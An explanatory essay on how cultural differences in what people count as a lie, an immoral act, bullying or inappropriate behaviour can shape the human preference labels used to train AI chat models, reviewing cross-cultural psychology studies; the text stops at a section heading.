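# How cultural differences in categories affect human preference data

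## Human judgements as training data, and what a category boundary is

Companies that build AI chat models train them partly on preference data, which records people's judgements about which of several replies is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses those judgements to score replies and then trains the model to earn higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The other main parts are training on example answers and on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF covers much of what those two don't, especially the style of a reply and preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

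The large developers still collect such data. In the technical document for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its summary of the training data for its Gemini models.

A rater is a person who makes these judgements, and a label is one rater's recorded judgement of one item. Raters come from many countries, and people from different countries can agree on everything that happened in a story and still disagree about whether somebody in it lied. If they disagree about model replies in the same way, the labels that a model learns from will also differ.

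### From a judgement to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, the text a user types. Lambert's example is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible reply curtly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run and some rest. A rater reads both and chooses one, or records how much better it is. Thousands of such choices train a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply to a prompt with a single number. It is trained to score the chosen reply higher than the rejected one. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

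*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and each ranking yielded a comparison for every pair of replies. In the final stage, the reward model scored replies in place of the raters, so it had to extend their interpretation of "harmful" to replies they had never seen.

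More recent datasets use more raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions for about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair of replies on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three labels that were closest together, and discarded the item if even those were more than two points apart. They reasoned that the task must then be too subjective, or that a rater had missed something important. The filter does not distinguish between these two very different problems.

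*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase that has spread through research papers, argues that preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Whether a slight tendency to call something a lie grows in the same way is a separate empirical question.

### Everyday words in the instructions

Raters need some account of what "better" means, and they usually get it in everyday words. A short instruction of the common kind might run:

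> Read the user's message and the two replies. Choose the better reply overall. A good reply is helpful, honest and harmless: it does what the user wants, does not mislead, and does not hurt anyone. Where these aims conflict, use your judgement.

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were longer but similar in kind. They said a harmless reply "should not cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people", and their examples included treating others with kindness and respect. These instructions explain one everyday word with several others, so raters still have to decide what counts as social harm or disrespect. For hard cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

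Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content. On a separate scale for toxicity, the middle score covered text that was "slightly toxic, or could be considered toxic by some people". A mildly offended rater would give that score, and so would a rater who was not offended but could imagine someone who would be.

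Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey, and all of them agreed that the instructions had made the task clear. Yet the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement surely arose because the replies were nearly equal in quality. Still, the fact that one rater finds the words clear is poor evidence that another rater applies them in the same way.

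### Clear cases, borderline cases and the line between them

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people organise most everyday categories around a prototype rather than a strict definition. The prototype is a best example or a bundle of typical features, and people judge other cases by how closely they resemble it. For example, people rate a penguin as a poorer example of a bird than a robin, though both are birds. For many categories the resemblance fades gradually, and the word alone does not settle whether a rug, for instance, is furniture.

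"Lie" works in a similar way. A seller who swears that a crashed car has never been in an accident is clearly lying, and one who reports the crash is clearly not. Less clear cases include a seller who is asked about accidents and replies only that the car runs beautifully, and a dinner guest who praises a bad meal. Someone who has to answer yes or no must put each of these cases on one side or the other. A person's category boundary is the line between the cases they count as falling under a word and the cases they don't. Two people's boundaries can differ because they apply the word to cases at different distances from the same prototype, or because they start from different prototypes.

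Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, review the evidence on how far people share their concepts. They distinguish the properties that someone takes to define a concept from the cases it covers, and report that agreement between people is low on both. People agree with their own earlier answers much more than with other people's, which suggests that the differences reflect stable personal versions of a concept and not just random variation. People are also largely unaware of these differences and assume that others mean the same thing they do. The review gives reasons to expect wider variation for social and abstract concepts, which people learn largely through language and convention, than for things they can see and touch. "Lie", "insult" and "harm" are all in the group where wider variation is expected.

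Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 participants to write short definitions of concepts, then tested whether a simple classifier could use the definitions to predict what each participant would count as an example of each concept. The classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of about 89% set by the participants' own consistency. The classifier may be responsible for part of the shortfall, but this evidence suggests that a person's definition gives only a rough idea of where they draw the boundary. A one-sentence definition of "honest" in a rater's instructions probably has the same weakness.

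### Five reasons why two raters may give different labels

Differing category boundaries are only one reason raters' labels differ. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, and separates systematic from random variation. One of the earlier lists it describes, by Sandri and colleagues (2023), has four entries: sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. "Subjectivity" is too coarse for a question about culture, because two raters may draw the boundary, use the scale or weigh the same considerations differently. They may also know different facts, or one of them may have answered carelessly.

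An invented reply illustrates all five. A user in Germany writes that a neighbour has invited her to dinner on 1 May. She is free that day but does not want to go, so she asks the model for a polite refusal. The model drafts a warm note saying she would have loved to come but has to work. Two raters, Alex and Kim, score the reply from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) under an instruction like the one above. Alex gives it a 3 and Kim a 6.

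They may *draw the boundary differently*. Both see that the excuse is untrue, but Alex counts any knowing untruth as a lie and marks the reply down for dishonesty. Kim considers polite excuses good manners and does not mark the reply down. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem with "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In psychological testing, such a question is said to lack measurement invariance because it does not measure the same thing in the same way for everyone who answers it. Asking each rater twice will not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer both times.

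Alex and Kim might instead *use the scale differently*. They think equally well of the note, which both find decent apart from one small lie, but Alex keeps the upper half of the scale for nearly perfect replies, while Kim gives sixes freely. Wang and colleagues may have found an example of this. Labels on their multilingual items clustered near the middle of the scale, while labels on the rest of the dataset clustered around "better" for one reply or the other. Different contractors had supplied the two sets of raters, and the researchers suspect that one contractor had trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the replies differed less in quality. Someone who looked only at the labels could easily have attributed the difference to culture.

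The raters may *weigh the same considerations differently*. Here Alex and Kim both call the excuse a lie and notice that it spares the neighbour's feelings, but Alex cares more about truthfulness and Kim cares more about tact. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared pairs of texts. They were unanimous on some pairs where the difference in quality was clear. When they disagreed, they had often noticed the same features, but some put narrative clarity ahead of emotional immediacy and others did the reverse. Seven people are too few to show how common this is. Instructions can also set the weights in advance. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Under those two rules, the same rater could give the dinner note a 6 and later a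 3 without changing their mind about what a lie is.

Alex and Kim may also disagree because they *know different facts*. Alex knows that the first of May is a public holiday in Germany, so the neighbour may well see through the excuse and take offence. Kim lives in the United States, where it is an ordinary working day, and sees nothing wrong with the note. A difference like this follows national borders and would look cultural in the data, but one sentence of background would remove it. Xu and Jurgens cite a real case in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics.

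Raters can also disagree because they interpret the text differently and so have different pictures of what happened. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their context, raters gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and counted answers as agreeing when the raters accepted them as equally correct, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations of the comment.

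Finally, someone may *answer carelessly*. Kim skims the prompt, misses that the user is free on 1 May, and takes the excuse for the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They doubt that inattention explains most such cases, because the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Often a rater has no view about a greeting but has to enter a number anyway. Either way, the data collector gets a label that doesn't reflect a settled judgement, so both cases can go under this heading.

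Disagreement alone is weak evidence of carelessness, though. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers recorded how raters read the replies. Raters who agreed with others had re-read more often, which suggests that care helps. But those who disagreed had more often gone back and forth between the two replies. The researchers take this as a sign of indecision, and it also suggests that these raters were putting some effort into the task.

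The record contains a 3 and a 6 in every version of the story, so a data collector can't tell from the two numbers which version is true. Boundary and weight are probably the hardest pair to tell apart. When Kim says the excuse "isn't really a lie", Kim may mean that it falls outside the category, or only that it is a lie nobody should mind.

### Culture, and two questions

Culture here means a group's shared, learned ways of sorting and judging. It includes what the group counts as a lie, how much weight it gives to tact, how it uses rating scales and some of its local knowledge. Because any of these can affect labels, a difference between two groups' labels does not by itself show that their category boundaries differ. Studies usually record a rater's country as a proxy for culture, which is convenient but imperfect.

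The mix of raters has often been a by-product of hiring. Among the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in a philosophical paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that raters' social and cultural perspectives may significantly influence the model, and that a group that is too uniform may leave it geared to a narrow set of expectations. They give the example of raters who like short, simple answers and so teach a model to oversimplify science. The mechanism is plausible, but each step needs separate evidence before it can be applied to category boundaries.

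The remaining questions are whether differences in category boundaries persist in the model after filtering, averaging and training, and what people who collect preference data should do about them when they choose raters and write the questions.

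## Which acts count as immoral or as lies

To show that two groups draw a category boundary differently, researchers need to measure separately what people think of an act, such as how harmful it is, and whether they apply the category's name to it. If the groups agree about the act but disagree about the name, they probably draw the boundary in different places. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports both measurements for the word "immoral" across three studies.

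### What people call immoral

In their first study, Buchtel and colleagues asked 609 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete a sentence that began "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". They sorted the 1,259 usable examples into 46 categories. Stealing and lying were among the most frequent in all five cities. Killing was among the ten most frequent categories in Vancouver and Melbourne, but the Chinese students almost never mentioned it. In Shanghai, littering and spitting in the street came first.

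The researchers then correlated the cities' category frequencies. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The frequencies for Vancouver and Melbourne were strongly correlated (.89), while those for Vancouver and Shanghai were almost uncorrelated (.07). Shanghai and Beijing were only moderately correlated (.46), so the label "Chinese" covers a good deal of variation here.

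People asked for examples mainly give what comes to mind first. Someone who would readily call killing immoral may instead write about littering they saw that morning. The second study therefore gave 480 new students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Beijing the same 26 acts, drawn from the first study's answers. The students labeled each act "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". Canadians and Australians answered so similarly that the researchers pooled them as "Western". The table gives the percentage of each group who chose "immoral" for nine of the acts.

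| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Lying about important things | 58% | 44% | 47% |
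| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |

In Beijing, 70% of the students called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Western students. For killing, the figures were 42% in Beijing and 81% among the Western students. The other 58% of the Beijing students also called killing wrong, but said that "immoral" was not the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may regard killing as a matter for the law, and as too extreme to be called immoral. They connect this to the Confucian tradition, in which people cultivate a good character through courtesy in small daily acts, and criminal law deals with those whose behavior falls far outside this standard. That explanation fits the answers, but the researchers have no direct evidence for it from the students.

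The two groups differed significantly on 15 of the 26 acts, and the differences ran in both directions. Beijing students called spitting immoral more often than the other group did, and killing less often. No general habit of answering could produce this pattern. If Beijing students were simply stricter, or ticked "immoral" more freely, they would have used the word more often for every act.

Some of these differences are about whether an act is wrong at all, rather than whether a wrong act counts as "immoral". Most Western students said that talking loudly in public was "not wrong at all", and that was also their most common answer on casual sex. On spitting, however, their most common answer was that it is wrong but not immoral, which is what most Beijing students said about killing. A yes-or-no question would have mixed these two kinds of disagreement together, so the three-answer format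 could also be useful to people who design rating tasks.

The middle answer also has a drawback, because it encourages people to look for a better word. A student who thinks "criminal" suits killing better than "immoral" may choose the middle answer, yet answer yes to "Is killing immoral?". With only two options, probably more than 42% of Beijing students would accept the word "immoral".

### Agreement about harm, disagreement about the word

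The third study's 443 participants were American and mainland Chinese adults recruited online, and students in Beijing. They classified the 26 acts as before, then also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was. For each act, the researchers compared each country's average ratings with the percentage of people who called the act immoral.

Chinese and American participants largely agreed on which acts were most harmful (their ratings correlated at .80), but they applied "immoral" differently. Among Americans, the percentage who called an act immoral correlated very strongly with its harm rating (.92) and less strongly with its incivility rating (.75). Among Chinese participants, that percentage correlated strongly with incivility (.83) but only weakly with harm (.27). With 26 acts, a correlation of .27 can't be distinguished from no relationship.

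Individual answers showed a similar but less extreme pattern. On a six-point scale, each American participant rated the acts they called immoral as more harmful (by 1.65 points on average) and more uncivilised (by 0.69) than the acts they called merely wrong. Chinese participants also rated the acts they called immoral as more harmful, by 0.36 points, but the gap in incivility was larger, at 0.84 points.

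This is close to the pattern that a boundary difference should produce, with one complication that Buchtel and colleagues report in their correlations but do not discuss much. The two countries agreed about harm but hardly at all about incivility (a correlation of .14). Americans tended to rate harmful acts as uncivilised too, while Chinese participants kept the two ideas separate. "Uncivilised" may therefore have a shifting boundary of its own. The high correlation between immorality and incivility in the Chinese data could also mean that the Chinese words for "immoral" and "uncivilised" have similar meanings, rather than that people judge an act immoral because they find it uncivilised.

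Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, avoided part of this problem by choosing acts that people in all three countries studied found equally uncivil. They asked 398 British, Spanish and Chinese adults to imagine seeing someone damage street furniture, drop litter or jump a queue. All three groups gave the acts an average incivility score of about 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the person responsible about equally uncivil. But the Chinese participants rated that person more immoral, averaging 5.96, compared with 5.63 for the Spanish and 5.56 for the British. A general habit of giving high scores is an unlikely explanation, because the groups' incivility ratings, on the same sort of scale, didn't differ.

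The gap is modest, though. The British average is well above the middle of the scale, even though Chen-Xia and colleagues write that participants from highly individualistic cultures did not consider uncivil people immoral. The Chinese participants also felt more uncomfortable about the acts, and this discomfort statistically explained part of their harsher verdict. They may therefore have felt more strongly about the same acts, whether or not they also applied the word "immoral" more widely. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform and selected them by nationality and where they had spent most of their lives. Some of the Chinese participants may have been living abroad, which would probably make them more like the Europeans.

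This gap may be much smaller than the one over spitting partly because the questions took different forms. On a graded scale, a British participant can rate a litterer as fairly immoral. Someone with the same opinion who has to choose the best word for littering may decide that "immoral" is too strong, and their answer then counts as rejecting the word.

### Is the difference only one of translation?

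A check with bilingual students suggests that the Chinese and English speakers were answering questions about equivalent words. Buchtel and colleagues translated "immoral" as *bu daode*, literally "not moral", after consulting dictionaries and official documents on moral education. They then tested the choice with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 who translated "immoral" freely, 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant. The other 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all chose *bu daode*.

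*Bu daode* is the standard Chinese translation of "immoral", but it may be inexact. For *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked about 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list, in their own language, at least five examples of either immoral or "uncultured" behaviour. In the Chinese answers, seven of the top ten items were the same for both, and being loud, littering and spitting were the top three in each. In the American answers, stealing was the only item in both top tens. Killing appeared in 82% of the American lists of immoral acts and 38% of the Lithuanian ones, but only one Chinese participant mentioned it.

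Lithuanians separated "immoral" from "uncultured" about as clearly as Americans did, so the contrast is not simply between English and every other language. But the samples differed in other ways. The Americans were paid online workers with a median age of 30, while the Chinese and Lithuanian participants were mostly younger people at universities.

Dranseika and colleagues then looked for a better Chinese translation of "immoral". They tried *bu lunli*, which concerns ethics and human relationships, and *bu hefa*, which means "unlawful", and concluded that neither is adequate. A good translator could have removed the difference if a better word had existed, but Chinese may divide up wrongdoing along other lines, as some languages do with bullying. If so, even a careful Chinese translation of a rater's instructions would change which acts count as immoral.

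The Hong Kong students' answers suggest that the word alone does not explain the difference. These students answered in Chinese and read the same written word for "immoral" as the students in Beijing and Shanghai. But 75% of them called killing immoral, close to the Western figure, and 42% called spitting immoral, about halfway between the Western and mainland Chinese figures. In the first study, their examples resembled those from Melbourne (.58) more than those from Beijing (.22) or Shanghai (.15). Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage, especially in moral education.

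Hong Kong has its own version of spoken Chinese, so the same written word may have acquired a different sense there. The studies cannot exclude this explanation. Either way, two groups who read the same question differ on which acts the word covers, and a company that treats all Chinese-language raters as one group would miss that difference.

Many raters also work in a second language, and none of these studies asked mainland Chinese people to apply the English word. The nearest evidence is about objects. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) asked bilingual Chinese participants and European Americans to group things. The Chinese participants relied more on relationships, as when someone puts a dog with its lead, and less on shared kinds, as when someone puts a dog with a cat. They did so in both Chinese and English, though people from the mainland and Taiwan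 gave more relational answers in Chinese. If moral words behave in the same way, asking everyone to work in English would shrink the difference between groups without removing it, but it is a considerable leap from how people group objects to how they apply moral words.

### The dispute over harm

The Chinese results bear on a debate in moral psychology about whether all moral judgement centres on harm. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that it does. They propose that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template in which somebody intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. In their example, readers told that a man "intentionally gished" a little girl, who then cried, conclude at once that he did something immoral, even though "gish" is not a word. According to the theory, people condemn an act more strongly the more it breaks a norm, provokes negative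 feelings and, above all, seems harmful.

Proponents of the theory, writing in the British magazine The Psychologist, describe moral judgement as "simply about categorisation", so the theory should apply to category boundaries. Critics writing on the website of SPSP, an American society for social psychologists, quote an especially strong version from 2012: "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". The correlation of .27 between harm and "immoral" in the Chinese data does not fit that version well.

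Schein and Gray can reply that harm in their theory means whatever people perceive as harm. Cultures can disagree about what damages a victim and about who or what can be one, including whole groups, future generations and the environment. A Beijing student might therefore condemn spitting because it seems to harm the community. Buchtel and colleagues anticipated this reply and asked for harm ratings partly to test it. Chinese participants could have rated spitting and littering as very harmful if they saw serious harm to society in them, but on the whole they ranked acts by harm much as Americans did.

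Defenders can answer that such ratings miss the harm that people sense immediately. Schein and Gray make this criticism of earlier research on supposedly harmless wrongs, such as eating a dog, which gave people plenty of time to reason about their answers. They argue that people do perceive harm in these acts when researchers measure quick, intuitive reactions. *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, by Schein, Ritter and Gray, adds three studies of disgusting acts. Perceived harm accounted for much of the connection between disgust and moral condemnation, and for all of it in many of the analyses. Repeating the Chinese study with quick judgements could show whether people also sense harm in spitting. Until then, the defence assumes that participants perceived harm they did not report.

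Killing is a different problem because everyone agrees that it is extremely harmful. A hidden perception of harm therefore cannot explain why more than half of the Beijing students preferred a word other than *bu daode* for it. The best reply is that all of these students still condemned killing as wrong. Perhaps *bu daode* covers only part of what "immoral" covers in English, and the theory is about condemnation, whatever people call it. Buchtel and colleagues allow for this, saying that nobody yet knows whether *bu daode* provokes the same reactions as "immoral". They find it strange to suppose that a murderer would face less social exclusion than someone who spits in the street.

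This reply is convincing, but it means giving up Schein and Gray's other claim, that perceived harm separates immoral acts from merely bad ones, because harm separates them poorly in the Chinese data. The theory may still explain why people everywhere condemn certain acts. But it does not predict which acts people in Beijing will call immoral, and a reward model learns from raters' labels.

### What counts as a lie

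With lying, it is easier to confuse classification with approval. Kim's comment that the dinner excuse "isn't really a lie" could mean that it doesn't count as a lie or that it is an acceptable one. Most of the cross-cultural research concerns modesty lies, in which someone denies or plays down a good deed or achievement.

*Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2001) found that Canadian adults classed denying one's own good deed as a lie, while Chinese adults did not. Unlike the Canadian adults, the Chinese adults also rated the denial positively and telling the truth about the deed negatively. Fu and colleagues attribute these differences to the value each culture places on modesty. It is hard to know which difference came first. People may approve of the denial because they don't see it as a lie, or they may be reluctant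 to call it a lie because they approve of it.

Other research suggests that cultures differ mostly in how much they approve of certain lies. Lee, Xu and colleagues read similar stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11 for *Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation* (2001). Children in all three places mostly agreed on which statements were lies, but differed on how good or bad they were. Older Chinese children in particular could recognise the denial as a lie and still think well of the child who told it.

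In later research, 401 adults in Canada, Singapore and China first classed each statement as a truth or a lie and then rated it from very bad to very good. Across all countries and types of lie, their classifications matched the researchers' about 95% of the time. Their ratings varied much more. People in China rated modesty lies more favourably than people in Canada or Singapore, who did not differ from each other. Most of the Singaporean participants were ethnically Chinese, so the difference seems to come from the society people live in rather than their ancestry.

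Ma, Chen and Yik (2026), in *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, examined how these judgements relate to each other in China. They told children and students about two characters who had each answered two of four test questions correctly, while their classmates had got everything wrong. One character reported their score accurately, and the other claimed to have got everything wrong too. In the first sample, which had already heard a story about boasting, 84% of participants picked the second character as the one who had not told the truth. In a new sample that had not heard that story, 73% did.

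On average, both samples still considered the honest character warmer and a better companion, but this preference was weaker among participants who recognised the other character as more modest. When Ma and colleagues asked which of the two deserved more praise, the students were almost evenly divided. Even in China, then, people disagree about modesty lies, and their approval depends partly on whether they see the lie as modest.

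These results make it doubtful that Chinese speakers in general fail to see modesty lies as lies. They do not settle the matter, because participants had no option such as "untrue, but not a lie", which would correspond to the middle answer in the research on "immoral". Ma and colleagues' participants had to name one of two characters, so anyone who thought neither had been untruthful could only guess, and half of those guesses would count as correct. Their first study also asked who "did not tell the truth", and a person can agree that a statement is untrue without calling it a lie. The adults in Canada, Singapore and China had to choose between "truth" and "lie", and few people would call a plainly false statement a truth.

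The evidence that cultures draw different boundaries is therefore much stronger for "immoral" than for "lie". For lies, the evidence better supports a difference in approval, and Fu and colleagues' result on classification has limited support from other studies. The distinction would affect a rater's labels. Suppose a user asks a model to draft a message denying that she paid for a colleague's leaving present. A rater who considers the message a lie but approves of it might score the draft low for honesty but high overall, while a rater who doesn't consider it a lie would score it high on both.

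### Students and older people

Most participants in these studies were students, who may not represent their countries, though this seems to matter little for the word "immoral". When Buchtel and colleagues compared Beijing students with Chinese adults recruited online, the two groups differed significantly on only two of the 26 acts. American adults did not differ significantly from the earlier Western students on any. The online adults were in their early thirties on average, so the studies provide little evidence of how older people use the word.

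Age affects how people judge lies. In the research in Canada, Singapore and China, half of the participants were about 60 or older. In Canada and China, the older adults rated polite lies negatively on average, while the younger adults rated them positively. Across the whole sample, age had about twice as large an effect on these ratings as country did. For modesty lies, country had a slightly larger effect than age, and the two age groups in China gave similar ratings. If one country's raters are mostly students and another's are mostly retired, a difference in how they label polite lies could easily be a difference between generations.

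## Which harms and social situations count as the same kind of thing

The studies of "immoral" compared one English word with its Chinese translation. Researchers on school bullying met the same problem in many languages, because their surveys had to ask children about "bullying" using the nearest local word. *Definitions of bullying* (Smith, Cowie and colleagues, 2002) examined what those words cover by showing 25 stick-figure cartoons of situations between pupils to 1,245 children aged 8 or 14 in 14 countries. The children judged whether various words from their own language applied to each cartoon.

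### Words for bullying

Koo (2005) gave a Korean version of the task to 160 pupils for a thesis on bullying in Korea. In one cartoon, two boys who dislike each other start to fight. In others, a pupil picks a fight with the same classmate every break time, insults somebody's skin colour, spreads nasty stories or never lets another child join in. A few show harmless acts, such as a boy lending a pen. For each word, pupils tick yes or no for every cartoon. The percentages of yes answers form a profile of the word, which researchers can compare with that of a word from another language.

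Smith and colleagues found that the 8-year-olds mainly separated aggressive cartoons from harmless ones. The 14-year-olds also separated ordinary fighting from physical bullying, and recognised verbal bullying and social exclusion as further kinds. From the older children's answers, the researchers drew up profiles of 67 words, which fell into six groups:

- bullying of all kinds
- verbal and physical bullying
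- verbal bullying only
- social exclusion
- physical aggression only
- mainly physical aggression

Koo obtained the original answers for the English "bullying" and the Japanese *ijime*, and compared them with the Korean results. The table gives the average percentage of pupils who applied each word to each kind of cartoon. *Wang-ta* roughly means severe exclusion and harassment, and *jun-ta* means harassment by a group.

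| Kind of cartoon | "Bullying" (England) | *Ijime* (Japan) | *Wang-ta* (Korea) | *Jun-ta* (Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Ordinary fights | 34% | 9% | 12% | 41% |
| Physical bullying | 94% | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Insults and rumours | 91% | 87% | 82% | 42% |
| Exclusion (not based on gender) | 63% | 51% | 67% | 34% |

*Ijime* is the usual Japanese counterpart of "bullying", and the two words match well for insults and rumours. But only half of the Japanese pupils surveyed accepted *ijime* as a word for physical bullying, while nearly all the English pupils accepted "bullying". If the Japanese pupils had simply been reluctant to tick yes, they should have accepted *ijime* less often for insults and rumours too.

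The two Korean words are even better evidence, because the same pupils judged both. More of them applied *jun-ta* than *wang-ta* to physical bullying, and far more applied *wang-ta* than *jun-ta* to insults. The pupils' upbringing and box-ticking habits were the same for both words, so the difference must come from the words. A dictionary could reasonably translate "bullying" as either word, and the choice would change which cases count. Koo mentions two earlier Korean surveys that used different terms and definitions and put the frequency of bullying at 32% and 12%, though differences between their samples may also have contributed to the gap.

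Two of the cartoons show exclusion based on gender, with girls who won't let a boy skip with them and boys who won't let a girl play football. Smith and colleagues had grouped these with the other exclusion cartoons, but in the Korean pupils' answers they were closer to the harmless ones. Koo's averages with and without these two cartoons imply that about 60% of the English pupils called such exclusion bullying. Only about 20% of the Japanese pupils called it *ijime*, and slightly fewer Korean pupils called it *wang-ta*. Koo argues that the original grouping, which was based mainly on Western answers, may have distorted the results for Japanese words too.

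The reason the pupils disagreed about gender is less clear. Someone who ticks "no" may think that nobody has been hurt, or may see another kind of wrong, such as unfairness. The cartoon task cannot separate these possibilities because it does not include ratings of how harmful each situation is, which Buchtel and colleagues used to separate them for "immoral".

Researchers can also choose a word that few of their participants would use. Koo described bullying to 100 pupils in Seoul and asked them to name it. The most common answer, from 27 pupils, was *wang-ta*, which was in none of the four popular dictionaries Koo had checked. Only seven gave either of the two terms the education ministry recommended to researchers. *Bullying in the Arab World* (2024) reports a similar mismatch in Arabic. Previous studies had used *tanammor*, a word connected with behaving like a tiger, but participants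 chose it less often than any other term. Someone translating instructions for raters could make the same mistake by relying on a dictionary or official usage.

In *Cultural factors*, Görzig, Wachs and Wright (2020) review later work and conclude that most of the languages studied have no exact match for "bullying". Compared with the English word, for instance, *ijime* emphasizes the group more, and the mainland Chinese *qifu* has more to do with the imbalance of power. "Bullying" also has a slightly broader meaning in England than in Canada or the United States, and it has come to include more social exclusion. Parts of the 2002 profiles may therefore be out of date.

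"Bullying" and *ijime* still largely overlap in meaning. According to *An Analysis of Differences in the Role of Friendships*, a comparison begun in 1998 found that the two were much alike in how common they were, their main types and how they changed with age. Raters using the two words would probably agree on most typical cases but differ on particular kinds, such as physical attacks without insults.

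### What is appropriate where

Raters also judge whether behaviour suits a setting, such as whether a suggested joke is fit for a funeral speech. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011), the best-known cross-cultural study of such judgements, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Respondents rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, including swearing, kissing and reading a newspaper, would be in 15 settings, such as a bank, a library and a party. The average rating for a setting shows how much it restricts people, and a country's average across all settings shows how much freedom its everyday situations allow.

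A separate questionnaire asked whether the country had many social norms and whether others would strongly disapprove of someone who behaved inappropriately. Gelfand calls a culture "tight" if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if it has weak norms and more tolerance. Discover's *Loose vs. tight societies* quotes her examples of fairly tight cultures (Singapore, Japan and Pakistan) and loose ones (New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States).

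These scores measure strictness. Everyone rates the same named behaviour, so a low rating for singing in a library shows that people disapprove of it, but not whether they consider it rude, harmful or immoral. An average over many behaviours also doesn't show which ones a country is strict about, so two countries could have the same score even if one objected mostly to swearing and the other mostly to arguing.

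*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies with a more individualistic morality, which puts care and liberty above values such as purity, tended to be more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. But they tended to be less permissive about behaviour that people thought would have bad consequences in a particular situation.

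Some societies are more permissive than others in general, which is again a difference in strictness. But overall strictness alone cannot explain why the same society is more lenient about vulgarity and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. People in different societies seem to find behaviour inappropriate for partly different reasons, much as harm and incivility predicted the use of "immoral" to different degrees in the United States and China.

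Suppose one model reply contains a crude joke for a group of friends, and another advises a user to take a long phone call in a quiet train carriage. These results suggest that raters from a more individualistic society might accept the joke and mark down the phone call, while raters from a less individualistic one might do the opposite. Ratings of appropriateness alone would not show why. The groups may disagree about what "inappropriate" covers, which would be a difference in category boundaries. Or both may notice the vulgarity and the inconvenience but care about them to different degrees, which would be a difference in weights.

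Eriksson and colleagues also compared their results with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A country's old ratings may therefore not match how its people would judge the same behaviour today.

### Who did it to whom

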